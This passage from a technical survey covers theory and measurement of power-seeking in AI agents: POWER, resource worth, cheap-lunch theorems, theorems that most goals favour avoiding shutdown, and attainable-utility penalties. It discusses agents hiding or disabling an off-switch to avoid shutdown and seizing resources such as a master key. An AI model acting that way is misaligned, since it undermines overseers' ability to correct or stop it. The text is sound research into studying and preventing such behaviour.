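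The share of goals a resource serves also depends on the kind of resource. A key helps only agents that want what is behind the door. Tarsney shows that if an option widens the range of possible outcomes in every direction, almost every agent will strictly prefer it and will accept a small enough risk to get it. He suggests that money, energy and compute may come close to meeting this condition, but says the claim involves quite a bit of idealisation.

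In a variant of the hall, the agent reaches the cell it wants only 80% of the time and otherwise gets nothing. There is no key, but the agent can fetch a vehicle that raises its chance of arriving to 95%. Every goal benefits in the same proportion, so fetching the vehicle is optimal for every goal when c is above 0.80/0.95, or 0.842, and for none when c is below that. At c = 0.85, fetching the vehicle is optimal for all goals and gains an average of 0.005. At the same c in the original example, fetching the key is optimal for only 36% of goals, but the option adds an average of 0.082, sixteen times as much. A researcher who reports only the share of goals would wrongly rank the vehicle as more important than the key.

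### Diminishing returns

Each additional cell is worth less than the one before. Going from n open cells to n + 1 adds

(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

The third cell in the hall adds 1/12 and the fourth adds 1/20, so the key is worth 2/15. An agent that does not yet know its goal should get access to one more cell only if c is above 1 − 1/(n + 1)², which quickly approaches 1 as n grows.

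| Cells already open | Gain from one more | Break-even c | Longest trip that pays at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.750 | 28 steps |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.889 | 11 steps |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.960 | 4 steps |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.992 | none |

The first cell is worth 1/2, and opening it after any delay is better than going without. Once ten cells are open, even a far-sighted agent should not spend a step on an eleventh before it knows its goal. So an agent that collects a few keys and then stops may be acting optimally, while one that keeps collecting may have passed the point where another key is worth the delay.

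Returns diminish here because the cells are substitutes for one another, but some resources work only in combination. If the door to the two locked cells had two locks, the first key would be worth nothing and the second would be worth 0.133. A researcher who gave each key separately to an agent with neither would conclude that both are useless. A researcher who took each key separately from an agent with both would value each at 0.133, for a total of twice what the pair is worth. Because the worth of a resource depends on what else the agent holds, a report should state those holdings alongside the figure.

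### Calculating these numbers elsewhere

For other small environments, the researcher can sample goals as for POWER and solve three versions for each goal. In the first, the agent starts with the resource. In the second, the resource does not exist. In the third, the agent starts without it but can acquire it in the usual way. The optimal values of these versions are W, N and F, respectively.

- The average of W − N is the worth of the resource.
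- The average of F − N is what the option to acquire it adds for an agent that knows its goal.
- The share of goals is the fraction for which F is greater than N by more than the numerical error of value iteration.
- For the blind gain, take the rewards collected on the way to the resource, add γᵈ times the optimal value on arrival with the resource in hand, subtract N, and average over goals.

The difference W − F measures what an agent saves by not having to make the trip. A researcher may be tempted to solve only those two versions and report this difference, because both states exist in the original environment, but it can be much smaller than the resource's worth. In the hall at c = 0.95 it is 0.019, a seventh of what the key is worth. In the kiosk it is 8, the amount the agent would pay for a reserve, compared with a worth of 24.9. In environments too large to solve, a researcher can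 bound a resource's worth by comparing planners with and without it.

### Regions and cheap lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) look for conditions under which acquiring resources must be optimal, without averaging over goals. They model an agent in a universe made up of separate regions. Each region's next state depends on its current state and the agent's action there. At every time step, the agent allocates resources among the regions, keeps any it doesn't allocate, and takes an action in each region. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and the action may use up resources, return them or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region's final state, and it follows the best feasible plan.

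Benson-Tilsen and Soares's central concept is the cheap lunch, a course of action within one region that at every step returns at least the resources it uses, and at some point yields new ones. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. They illustrate the cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example, because it requires every step to return what it uses.

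Suppose an agent has a plan that gains no resources from a certain region, and that it is indifferent to the region, meaning that its utility does not depend on the region's state. Suppose also that the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the plan leaves unused. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a lemma that the agent can add the lunch to its plan and achieve exactly the same utility. The plan relied on nothing from the region, and the lunch returns all the resources it uses, so the agent always has at least the resources it had before. It can carry out the rest of the plan unchanged, and changes to the region do not affect its utility.

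Three theorems build on this:

- If an optimal plan leaves enough resources unused for a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then at least one optimal plan takes new resources from that region.
- If those resources make possible a plan that does better elsewhere than any plan without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

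The theorem about at least one optimal plan is much weaker than it may sound, because leaving the region alone can be just as good. The second requires the resources to have positive worth for the agent's particular goal. The third requires that worth to outweigh the agent's concern for the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's "Bit Universe" example illustrates the difference. Each region is a row of bits that are 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

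In an example with two regions of four bits each, the agent gives each 1 in its home region a weight of 1 and is indifferent to the other region. If the home region is all 0s, the agent can burn two of its own bits and flip the other two, for a utility of 2. It can reach 4 by burning all four bits of the other region instead, so every optimal plan burns them all. If the home region has three 1s and a single 0, the agent needs only one unit of energy. Every optimal plan then burns at least one bit of the other region, and burning the remaining three doesn't change the agent's utility. If the home region is already all 1s, burning bits in the other region neither raises nor lowers the agent's utility.

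Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that even when the agent gives the other region some weight, an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 there, because the agent burns the rest or turns them into 1s. They argue from results like these that anyone who expects a powerful agent to leave a region alone has to show that the resources there are not worth what the agent would use up to take them.

That is a question about break-even costs, and the model leaves out most of the costs. By definition, a cheap lunch causes no lasting loss of resources. The model has no discounting, only the final state counts, and the agent can extend its plan, so delay does not lower the agent's utility. The agent also acts in every region at once, so work in one never takes time from another. In the hall, by contrast, the d-step trip is the only reason not to fetch the key. If the trip took no steps, fetching the key would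 be among the optimal choices for every goal and necessary for half of them.

The theorems depend just as much on additive utility. Suppose the agent values the 1s in its home region only as long as the other region stays intact. It has no separate preference about the other region's state, but burning a single bit there would destroy everything it values. The theorems do not cover this agent because no sum of separate regional utilities can represent its goal.

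The assumption that the agent cares little or nothing about the region has drawn the most criticism. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds it plausible but unsurprising that an agent indifferent to humanity would treat humanity badly, and compares this to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He notes that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could give the human region a large weight. The agent would then move resources into that region. He adds that risk aversion, bounded utility or moral constraints could also make an agent less willing to strip one region to benefit another.

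Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple and assumes an agent that finds the best plan, so it can't show when an agent of limited ability would start to take resources. The model accounts for other agents only by assuming that the agent can predict how each region will respond, including regions where someone might object to losing the resources.

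## Which goals to average over, and what holds for most of them

POWER and the worth of a resource both depend on the goal distribution, and most of the examples so far have used independent uniform rewards. Another distribution can reverse a ranking. In an extreme case from Turner and colleagues, the only goal gives a reward of 1 per step for staying in a dead end such as shutdown. That dead end then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, while a state that leads to a thousand other states but not to shutdown has a POWER of 0.

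A researcher can look for claims that hold for most rearrangements of any goal, compare positions without settling on a distribution over goals, or choose the goals deliberately and defend the choice.

### Rearranging a goal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate the counting approach with a simplified game of Pac-Man. The player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and finish with either an apple or a cherry. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

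| Death | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

Survival is best in four of the six cases. This holds for any three different numbers, because the highest one falls on each outcome equally often. A goal's orbit is the set of all its rearrangements. A claim about every orbit covers every possible goal without assigning a probability to any of them.

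A goal distribution has an orbit too, since applying the same rearrangement to all its goals produces another distribution. If a distribution's goals reward only shutdown, its orbit contains one distribution for each state in the environment, with goals that reward only that state.

Turner and colleagues say an inequality holds for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions strictly satisfy it as strictly violate it. If ties count as satisfying it, the inequality then holds for at least half of every orbit.

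### The swapping argument

The central result about states is that a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions. The condition for having "more options" is strict. Some swap of states must turn every option worth having at the state with fewer options into an option at the state with more. An option is worth having if it is the single best choice for at least one goal.

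The partly open state, P, and the fully open state, F, from the earlier calculation meet this condition. An agent in P can stay there or alternate between P and a neighbouring state. An agent in F can stay there, alternate between F and its neighbour, or move to that neighbour and remain. The swap exchanges P with F, and P's neighbour with F's.

Take any goal under which P has a higher optimal value than F, such as one that pays 1 in P and its neighbour and nothing elsewhere. Write V for optimal value under this goal and V′ for optimal value after swapping the rewards. Then

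V′(F) ≥ V(P) > V(F) ≥ V′(P).

The first step holds because F offers a copy of everything P offers, and the swap has moved P's rewards onto that copy. The middle step is the starting assumption. The last step holds because everything P offers after the swap is a copy of something F offered before it. So whenever a goal puts P ahead, the swapped goal puts F ahead. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so the goals that put P ahead cannot outnumber those that put F ahead. A similar argument proves the result for POWER and for whole distributions.

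If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The inequality holds for at least half of the orbit, so it must hold for that member. The fully open state therefore has at least as much POWER as the partly open one for any rewards drawn this way, including non-uniform ones.

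These majority results have two limitations. Turner and colleagues count every member of an orbit equally, though they point out that people may be much more likely to specify some members than others. The results also compare only two states at a time. Most distributions rank the dead end no higher than the partly open state, and most rank the partly open state no higher than the fully open one, but the two majorities may differ, so it doesn't follow that most distributions produce the full ranking.

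### Shutdown in a toy environment

An agent that maximises its long-run average reward can ignore the rewards it collects on the way and consider only where it ends up. Suppose such an agent can settle permanently in at least two states. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any one of these states, at least half of the goals in every orbit make it optimal to end up somewhere else.

An agent that would not stay in a state may still pass through it, as a robot may cross the centre of a room without idling there. But an agent can never leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so one that will end up elsewhere has to avoid that state entirely.

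In Turner and colleagues' toy environment, the agent starts at a junction with three paths. One leads to shutdown, one to the partly open state and its neighbour, and one to the fully open state and its neighbour. The agent can settle in four states: shutdown, the partly open state, the fully open state and the fully open state's neighbour. The theorem guarantees that at least half of every orbit favours avoiding shutdown.

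Turner and Tadepalli prove that a larger number of possible swaps strengthens the guarantee, a question Turner and colleagues had left open. In the toy environment, shutdown's reward can be swapped with that of any of the other three settling places. Each goal that makes shutdown the best of the four has three counterparts that make another place better, and no two such goals share a counterpart, so at least three-quarters of the goals in every orbit favour avoiding shutdown. In general, if one set of outcomes contains n separate copies of another, the larger set is at least as good a choice for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in every orbit.

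With independent uniform rewards, avoiding shutdown is optimal for 76.5% of goals, so the bound is close to exact here. This is slightly above three-quarters because the agent can also alternate between the partly open state and its neighbour, which is sometimes better than staying in one state. In full Pac-Man, where the surviving player can reach a huge number of configurations, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

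Both shutdown results assume that delay doesn't reduce the reward. In the hall with four cells and a key, the two locked cells are a copy of the two open ones, so if fetching the key didn't reduce the reward, it would be among the best choices for at least half of every orbit. If fetching it shrinks the reward by 5%, the symmetry breaks, and the share of goals that favor the key falls to 45% under uniform rewards. A theorem about most goals therefore can't replace calculating the break-even reduction, even for a fairly far-sighted agent.

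### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli's main result is that the same majorities appear for many agents that do not choose the best outcome. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if rearranging the goal can shift the choice from one set of outcomes to another. An agent that picks death regardless of its goal is not retargetable.

The six Pac-Man goals show how this works for three other decision rules:

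- An agent that picks the outcome with the *lowest* utility survives under four of the six goals.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. It survives with a probability of at least 99% under four goals and less than 1% under the other two.
- A satisficing agent picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3. It is certain to survive under two goals and has an even chance under the other four.

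The first of these agents does as badly as possible at its own goal, so the ability to achieve goals is of no use to it. It still usually survives, because there are two ways to survive and one way to die. Such a majority shows how many outcomes each option leads to, but not whether survival or a resource makes the agent better off, which is what a resource's worth measures.

### Comparing positions without a distribution

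Tarsney avoids choosing a distribution by asking what holds for all distributions that meet a few weak conditions. His agents maximise expected utility over the final outcomes of a finite decision tree. A lottery assigns a probability to each of those outcomes, and at each position in the tree there is a set of lotteries that the agent can bring about.

He treats a goal as randomly generated if its distribution meets three conditions. Every rearrangement of utilities among the outcomes must be equally likely, no region of possible goals may have zero probability, and the agent must almost never be indifferent between all outcomes. These conditions represent ignorance about what the agent wants, and many distributions meet them.

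He then defines several ways in which position A can give an agent more power than position B.

| Ordering | When A ranks above B | Guarantee for an agent with a randomly generated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | It is more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | Every lottery that B offers lies strictly inside the set that A offers | It chooses A with probability 1 |
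| Permuted inclusion | The condition for inclusion holds after some relabelling of B's outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | The condition for interiority holds after some relabelling of B's outcomes | It is more likely to choose A than B |

A free key in the four-cell hall is a case of inclusion. If there are no ties, the key helps the half of agents whose favourite cell is locked, and the other half are indifferent. Tarsney's agents choose at random when indifferent, so three-quarters of them would take the key. Survival is another case, provided the agent could stay alive and do nothing and thereby produce the same lottery as if it were destroyed. Free information is also a case, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

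Interiority requires the resource to help the agent whatever its goal. Suppose there are three outcomes. Without the resource, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. With it, the agent can give any one a probability of 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. For an agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the resource raises expected utility from 0.7 to 0.85. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes gains.

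How much risk an agent should take to get the resource depends on its goal. An agent that values only one of the three outcomes would accept up to a 25% risk of ending with its worst outcome, while an agent that is happy with two of the three would accept up to 11%. For all other goals, the highest acceptable risk is between these figures.

Money, energy and compute may come close to this condition because they raise an agent's chance of success at whatever it attempts, but Tarsney's comparison is idealised. A lottery that gives some outcome zero probability lies on the edge of the space of lotteries, so it can't lie strictly inside any set of them. The condition therefore fails whenever an agent without the resource can already rule out even one outcome. In a deterministic gridworld, the agent can bring about at least one outcome for certain, so no resource meets the condition.

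Permuted inclusion is much easier to satisfy, but its guarantee is weak. In Tarsney's example, going up gives the agent outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down ranks higher under permuted inclusion. Yet agents go up if they prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if they prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, so half of all agents go each way. The second lower lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

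### No ordering ranks every pair

All four orderings leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable for any ordering that reliably predicts which position a random agent will choose.

His proof compares two positions. With ten outcomes, the first position lets the agent rule out one outcome and get each of the other nine with equal probability. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 while the others stay at 1/12 each.

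In a population of agents that are easy to please, each has a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other nine. They expect a utility of 1 from the first position, where they can rule out the bad outcome, and 11/12 from the second, where they can only make a good one more likely, so they all choose the first. Agents that are hard to please have a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest. They expect 1/9 from the first position and 1/4 from the second, so they all choose the second.

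Both populations treat the ten outcomes symmetrically. They exclude most possible goals, which Tarsney's conditions forbid, but permitted distributions can come arbitrarily close to either population. Any ranking of the two positions, including a tie, will therefore be wrong about at least one of the populations.

POWER and average optimal value give every state a number, which lets them rank every pair of states but can also mislead. With independent uniform utilities, the average optimal value is 0.545 for the position that rules out an outcome and 0.568 for the one that boosts an outcome. A researcher who relied on that ranking would wrongly predict the choice of nearly every agent that is easy to please.

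Tarsney expects his orderings to be more informative about agents that might gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent with almost any goal would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome. In a sandbox, control over the simulator would come close to such power. Ordinary keys, tools and sums of money rarely do, so a researcher studying them has to make some assumption about the agent's goals.

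### What counts as a state

Assigning independent rewards to states makes the results depend on how the researcher divides the world into states, so the assumption isn't neutral. Suppose an agent chooses one of three rooms to rest in, and each has an independent reward. Each room is then best for a third of the goals. If the researcher instead describes one room as m states, such as m positions of a chair that the agent can move, that room becomes best for m/(m + 2) of the goals, which is 83% for ten positions and 99.98% for ten thousand.

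The extreme case is a state that records the agent's whole history, as in the locked room with the useless keypad. In a deterministic environment with the same number of actions at every step, the tree of possible futures then has the same shape from every state, so every state has the same POWER. If the record stops at shutdown, the shutdown state's POWER falls to 1/2 under uniform rewards.

A forum commenter called ofer used this to object that, without a well-chosen reward distribution, POWER depends on arbitrary design choices. For example, unrolling the environment into a tree that branches equally at every point gives all states equal POWER. Turner quotes the objection in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*.

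In *MDPs are not subjective*, published on his own site, Turner argues that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of the task determine the model, so the power-seeking theorems do not rest on subjective modelling choices of this kind. He once believed that they did. If researchers were free to choose the model, they could treat what looks like one end state as a million states and conclude that optimal policies would tend to go there.

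This is a good answer for a simple reinforcement-learning agent, whose programmers have to specify what it observes and what it can do. It helps less with a language-model agent that receives a full transcript of its actions, because that agent's states do record the history. Under independent rewards, every position in a deterministic sandbox would then have equal POWER as long as the agent always had the same number of actions. We can use Turner's reply to determine which states the agent has, but we still have to decide which goals over those states are plausible.

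A researcher can avoid the problem by defining goals over facts about the world before choosing a state description. Suppose each goal assigns a reward to each of nine rooms. Adding a history to the state makes no difference if the reward still depends only on the room, because the agent can earn the same rewards as before. Splitting states changes POWER only if the researcher also draws a new reward for every new state, and the resulting goals are strange. With two actions per step, a goal that gives an independent reward to every possible 20-step history takes more than a million numbers to specify, compared with nine for a goal over the rooms.

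Whether goals reward actions or their consequences matters just as much. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player has five actions and starts above a ladder. If goals reward the first action itself, at least four-fifths of the goals in every orbit favour an action other than climbing down. But if the player will die unless it climbs down at once, most goals that reward later outcomes favour climbing down. Both calculations are correct, but only the one based on outcomes bears on whether climbing down is useful as a means.

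### Goals that pay for the resource

Most sandboxes include what the agent is carrying in the state. With an independent reward for each state, the agent is then rewarded directly for holding the resource, or for not holding it. The calculation therefore mixes the resource's value as an end with its value as a means, and the effect can be large.

Suppose the key in the hall opens nothing. The agent can enter the same two cells with or without it, and fetching it reduces the eventual reward by 5%, so the key should be worthless. But if every combination of cell and inventory has its own reward drawn from a uniform distribution, fetching the key gives the agent two new rewards to choose from. Fetching it is then optimal for 45% of goals. The real key, which opens two more cells, has the same share when goals depend only on the cell, so the share alone doesn't show whether a key opens anything.

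The real key looks better than it should under these goals as well. An agent that fetches it can choose among four new rewards, so the share rises from 45% to 60%.

In another analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli reward the agent for the items it holds at the end. Each goal assigns values to four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets), and the reward is the total value of the items held. The first room contains only a key, so the agent has to leave to find the others. At least three times as many rearrangements of the four values favour leaving as favour staying.

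This is good evidence that leaving the room is a useful means for agents that want items, but not that gathering items is a useful means to anything else, because the goals reward items directly. The key is a mixed case, since it has value of its own and also gives access to other rooms.

The example also shows that an agent's goal makes a difference only if the agent is capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli infer from earlier experiments that DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never reached the first key. Changing the items' values could not have changed what DQN learned, because it never received a reward for any of them.

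### Choosing goals for a sandbox

The simplest remedy is to separate facts about outcomes from facts about resources, and to let rewards depend only on outcomes. In a simulated shop, outcomes might include the orders delivered, how long customers waited and the money paid out to the owner. Cash in the till, unsold stock and supplier passwords would be resources. The same thing can be in both groups, as money is here, if the model distinguishes what the agent has handed over from what it still holds.

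A good way to check this separation is to add a useless resource to the sandbox, one that takes some effort to collect and affects nothing else, and repeat the calculation. Collecting it should be optimal for none of the goals. If it is optimal for any of them, the goals reward possession or the state description is creating spurious outcomes.

Leaving out the resource does not make the remaining goals realistic. If each state's reward is drawn independently, a large room still counts for more than a small one when the researcher represents it with more states. Most of the goals also resemble noise. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than picking them arbitrarily, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not reward seeking power.

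Goals built from a few features are more realistic. A researcher might draw random weights for speed, cost and the number of orders filled, then use the weighted sum as the goal. Goals with shorter descriptions could also count more heavily in the average, though which goals those are depends on the language used to describe them.

A more direct approach is to list the tasks that people would give an agent in the sandbox and weight each by how common it is. The average then measures how much the resource would help with a typical request. But whoever writes the list largely determines the result. If each task sends the agent to one cell of the hall and gives a reward of 1 for getting there, the value of the key is the fraction of tasks that name a locked cell. Records of real requests are therefore a better basis than tasks invented for the test.

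A task list also describes what people ask an agent to do, which may differ from what the agent pursues. Turner and Tadepalli warn that training an agent on a reward function shapes its behaviour but does not ensure that it will pursue that reward in new situations. Testing whether a resource would help with an unknown goal therefore requires a wider range of goals than the list contains.

No single distribution suits every purpose, so it is safest to report results under several. The table does this for the hall, with a trip that reduces the eventual reward by 5%. As before, the worth of the key is measured by comparing an agent that has it with one that can never get it.

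| Goal distribution | Worth of the real key | Share of goals for which fetching it is optimal | Share for a key that opens nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform reward for each cell | 0.133 | 45% | 0% |
| Independent uniform reward for each combination of cell and inventory | 0.133 | 60% | 45% |
| One random cell pays 1 and the others 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 0% |
| One random cell pays 0 and the others 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
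| One cell per task pays 1, and nine tasks in ten name an open cell | 0.100 | 10% | 0% |

The second distribution fails the check and should be dropped. The other four give different results for the real key, even though the building is the same. Three of them treat the cells symmetrically, so ignorance about which cell the agent prefers is not enough to determine the result. The result also depends on how picky the agent is. An agent that would be content in all but one of the cells can always find a good open cell, so it has no reason to fetch the key. An agent that wants one particular cell has an even chance of needing the key.

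In the full set of results, the key matters a good deal to agents with exacting goals, little for the listed tasks, and not at all to agents with easily satisfied goals. Reporting only the first row would overstate the key's importance by suggesting that nearly half of all agents should fetch it. If the tester has told the agent exactly what to do, the report should also give the result for that task, since the key may be useless for it.

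## Attainable utility and empowerment: measuring power during a run

The calculations so far describe an environment before any agent runs in it. A researcher with the log of a run may also want to know at which steps the agent gained or lost the ability to achieve goals. Attainable utility is the optimal value an agent could reach for one goal from its current state. It can change with every action, so tracking it for several goals gives a measure of the agent's power throughout the run.

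The idea comes from work on side effects. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) wanted to stop agents from doing lasting damage while pursuing a badly specified reward. If a factory robot breaks a machine because its reward function leaves out machines, its designers can correct the reward, but the robot can no longer do the work that needed the machine. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) subtracts a penalty from the reward when an action changes what the agent could achieve under other goals. Turner later described the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its goal only after it has started to act. The agent in the hall was in the same position when it had to decide about the key before learning which cells were valuable.

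### From auxiliary goals to a penalty

AUP relies on Q-functions. For a given goal, Q(s, a) is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy for that goal afterwards. The method has six steps:

1. Choose some auxiliary goals, which need not resemble the task.
2. Learn a Q-function for each of them: Q₁, Q₂ and so on.
3. For each action the agent could take now, subtract the Q-value of doing nothing (written ∅) from the Q-value of the action.
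4. Ignore the signs of these differences and add them up.
5. Divide the total by the sum of the Q-values of doing nothing.
6. Multiply by a weight λ and subtract the result from the task reward R.

As a formula,

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

The division matters because the scale of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. Multiplying them all by ten would leave the best policy for each goal unchanged but make the undivided penalty ten times as large. This division works only if the auxiliary rewards are positive. Otherwise, the designer can divide by the penalty for some mild action instead.

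After scaling, an action that makes every auxiliary goal worthless incurs a penalty of exactly λ. In most of the tests described below, reaching a goal square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can earn nothing more under any auxiliary goal. The net reward for reaching the square is therefore 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never goes there.

The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Turner and colleagues considered two other baselines. Comparing the present with the starting state would penalise the agent for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing it with a world in which the agent had never acted can give the agent an incentive to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt would keep incurring a penalty for as long as the vase stayed intact, so it might collect its reward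 and then put the vase back on the belt.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off can raise its attainable utility for almost every goal by hiding, and hiding would go unpenalized if only losses counted.

### Keeping the sign

A researcher who wants to measure accumulation should keep the sign of each difference. Suppose an agent works in a simulated office, and the researcher tracks its attainable utility for delivering parcels, repairing machines and answering customers. If the agent does nothing, the three values are 6, 5 and 4. The table gives invented figures for three actions.

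| Action | Parcels | Repairs | Customers | Absolute sum | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a master key that a guard is about to collect | +2 | +2 | +1 | 5 | +5 |
| Drop its own access card down the lift shaft | −2 | −2 | −1 | 5 | −5 |
| Spend the shared budget on spare parts | −1 | +3 | −1 | 5 | +1 |

AUP penalises all three actions equally, by a third of λ. The signed changes show that the key improves the agent's position for every goal, losing the card worsens it for every goal, and buying the parts trades off two goals against the third. The changes need to be checked goal by goal, because a signed sum of +1 could also come from a small gain on all three. A rise across many goals indicates a useful acquisition, and the Q-values already account for any delay in making it.

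If rewards depend only on the state, the current reward cancels out of the signed change. The mean signed change over a goal distribution is then γ times the difference in average optimal value between the state that follows the action and the state that follows doing nothing. Under independent uniform rewards, this equals γ²/(1 − γ) times the difference in POWER. A few auxiliary goals sampled from the distribution give a noisy estimate of this mean. The auxiliary goals should also reward outcomes, not possession, for the reasons given earlier.

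The signed change, like the difference in POWER between neighbouring states, is small if the agent can still take the resource one step later, however valuable the resource is. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 10 for entering a locked room, the agent needs one step to take the key and another to enter, and γ = 0.99. Taking the key now is worth 10 × 0.99², or 9.80. If the agent can still take the key at the next step, doing nothing is worth 9.70, so the signed change is only 0.10. If this is the last chance to take it, doing nothing is worth 0 and the signed change is 9.80, about a hundred times as large.

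Doing nothing always has a signed change of zero, even when it means losing a resource forever. A researcher should therefore also record, at each step, the largest signed sum among the actions available to the agent. Failure to accumulate is informative if the agent repeatedly passes up gains of 5, but not if the largest available gain was never more than 0.1.

### Tests on small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with a side effect that the task reward ignored. The agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet that was on its way to someone. A performance score hidden from the agent added 1 for completing the task and subtracted 2 for causing the side effect.

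The agent had 30 auxiliary goals by default, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. It learned their Q-functions over 6,000 episodes and acted completely at random in the first 4,000. The discount rate was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. Turner and colleagues then varied the design to see which parts mattered.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, no penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
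| AUP, planning nine steps ahead with a perfect model | None |
| AUP without a model | Off-switch |
| AUP penalising only losses | Off-switch |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP compared with a world where the agent never acted | Vase |
| Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach | Off-switch, vase |

The agent without a model failed the off-switch test for the same reason that a key within reach produces a small signed change. It had two steps in which to disable the switch, and the Q-value of doing nothing at the first step was calculated as if the agent would disable the switch at the second. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is on, disabling the switch immediately therefore changed attainable utility by only 1. Compared with actual shutdown, the change is 250.

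The planning agents avoided this by comparing the auxiliary values after two longer sequences: taking an action and then doing nothing until the ninth step, and doing nothing throughout. A researcher with a model of the sandbox can do the same with signed changes. This detects any opportunity that disappears within the nine steps, but not the value of a key that stays on its hook indefinitely.

In the crate test, as few as five random goals were enough to discourage the side effect. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that optimal values for different goals are correlated, since otherwise it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one that happened to discourage it. Part of the correlation probably comes from how they generated the goals. If every arrangement of agent and crate has its own random reward, trapping the crate removes many possible rewards and so lowers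 the optimal value for most goals. Goals that depend only on the agent's location might be much less sensitive to the crate.

### One learned goal in a larger world

A random reward for every state is impractical in an environment with billions of states, because no agent could learn the resulting Q-function. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended AUP to SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, and the agent can move, create cells, destroy cells or do nothing. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Patterns of green cells don't affect the reward, and the agent can easily wreck them on the way. The side-effect score measures how much the final green patterns differ from what they would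 have been without the agent.

Turner and colleagues used a neural network to generate a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, then learned to reduce each observation to one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning the Q-function for this reward, then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

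The table compares the results with those of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, fewer green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
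| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

One learned goal was therefore enough to reduce damage to green patterns on all four tasks, usually without reducing reward. Using a random projection of the observation instead of the autoencoder made little difference on three tasks but cut side effects by 48% on the one with random yellow cells. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same environments they were trained on, and the results varied depending on which environments were randomly generated.

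Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because extra goals had reduced side effects on the small grids. The penalty also appeared to speed up learning of the task itself, but they could not say how much of its effect came from this. Higher values of λ made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving.

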